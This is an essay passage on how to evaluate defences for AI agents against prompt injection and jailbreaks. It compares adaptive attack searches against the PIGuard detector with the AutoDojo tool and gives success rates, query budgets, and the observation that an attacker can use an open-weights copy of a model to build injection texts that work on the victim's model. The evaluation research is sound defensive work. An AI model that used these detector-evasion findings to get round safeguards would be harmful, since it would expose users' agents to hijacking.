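Critics of worst-case tests object that few real attackers have unlimited tries and full knowledge of the defence. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence is useful if it makes attacks require much more computation, and that evaluators should limit how much the attacker can use. They point out that Apple's Face ID gets much of its security from keeping its model's parameters secret.

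They add that someone who has a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse, so resisting jailbreaks from them achieves little. This is a good argument about jailbreaks, but it does not extend to injections, because retraining an open model changes only the attacker's copy, not the victim's. The attacker can still use their copy to develop a text that works on the victim's.

Nasr and colleagues reply, following Kerckhoffs, that a defence has to withstand the strongest attacker. Their results also weaken the objection about unlimited tries, because the searches were capped at 800 queries and half of the successful ones against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 46 or fewer.

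The objection is stronger when it concerns knowledge and feedback. Nasr and colleagues' search built a text for one known case and could see the agent's actions and the detector's scores. It beat PIGuard in 71% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AutoDojo, without that knowledge or feedback, succeeded in 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and the rules for counting success differ, so feedback cannot explain the whole gap. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo the detector's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search had concentrated on passing the detector and wrote texts that the agent was less likely to obey. Extra tries helped only a little, raising success from 26.0% after two revisions to 30.8% after 12.

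The right standard depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether an agent may make payments without asking needs to know whether any attack that an attacker has the resources to run would work, because one success could empty an account. Someone estimating losses across many users needs the success rate of a typical attempt, and by that measure an imperfect defence can be valuable. If MELON cut the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%, as it seemed to in one competition scenario, an attack text read by 1,000 agents would succeed about four times instead of 111.
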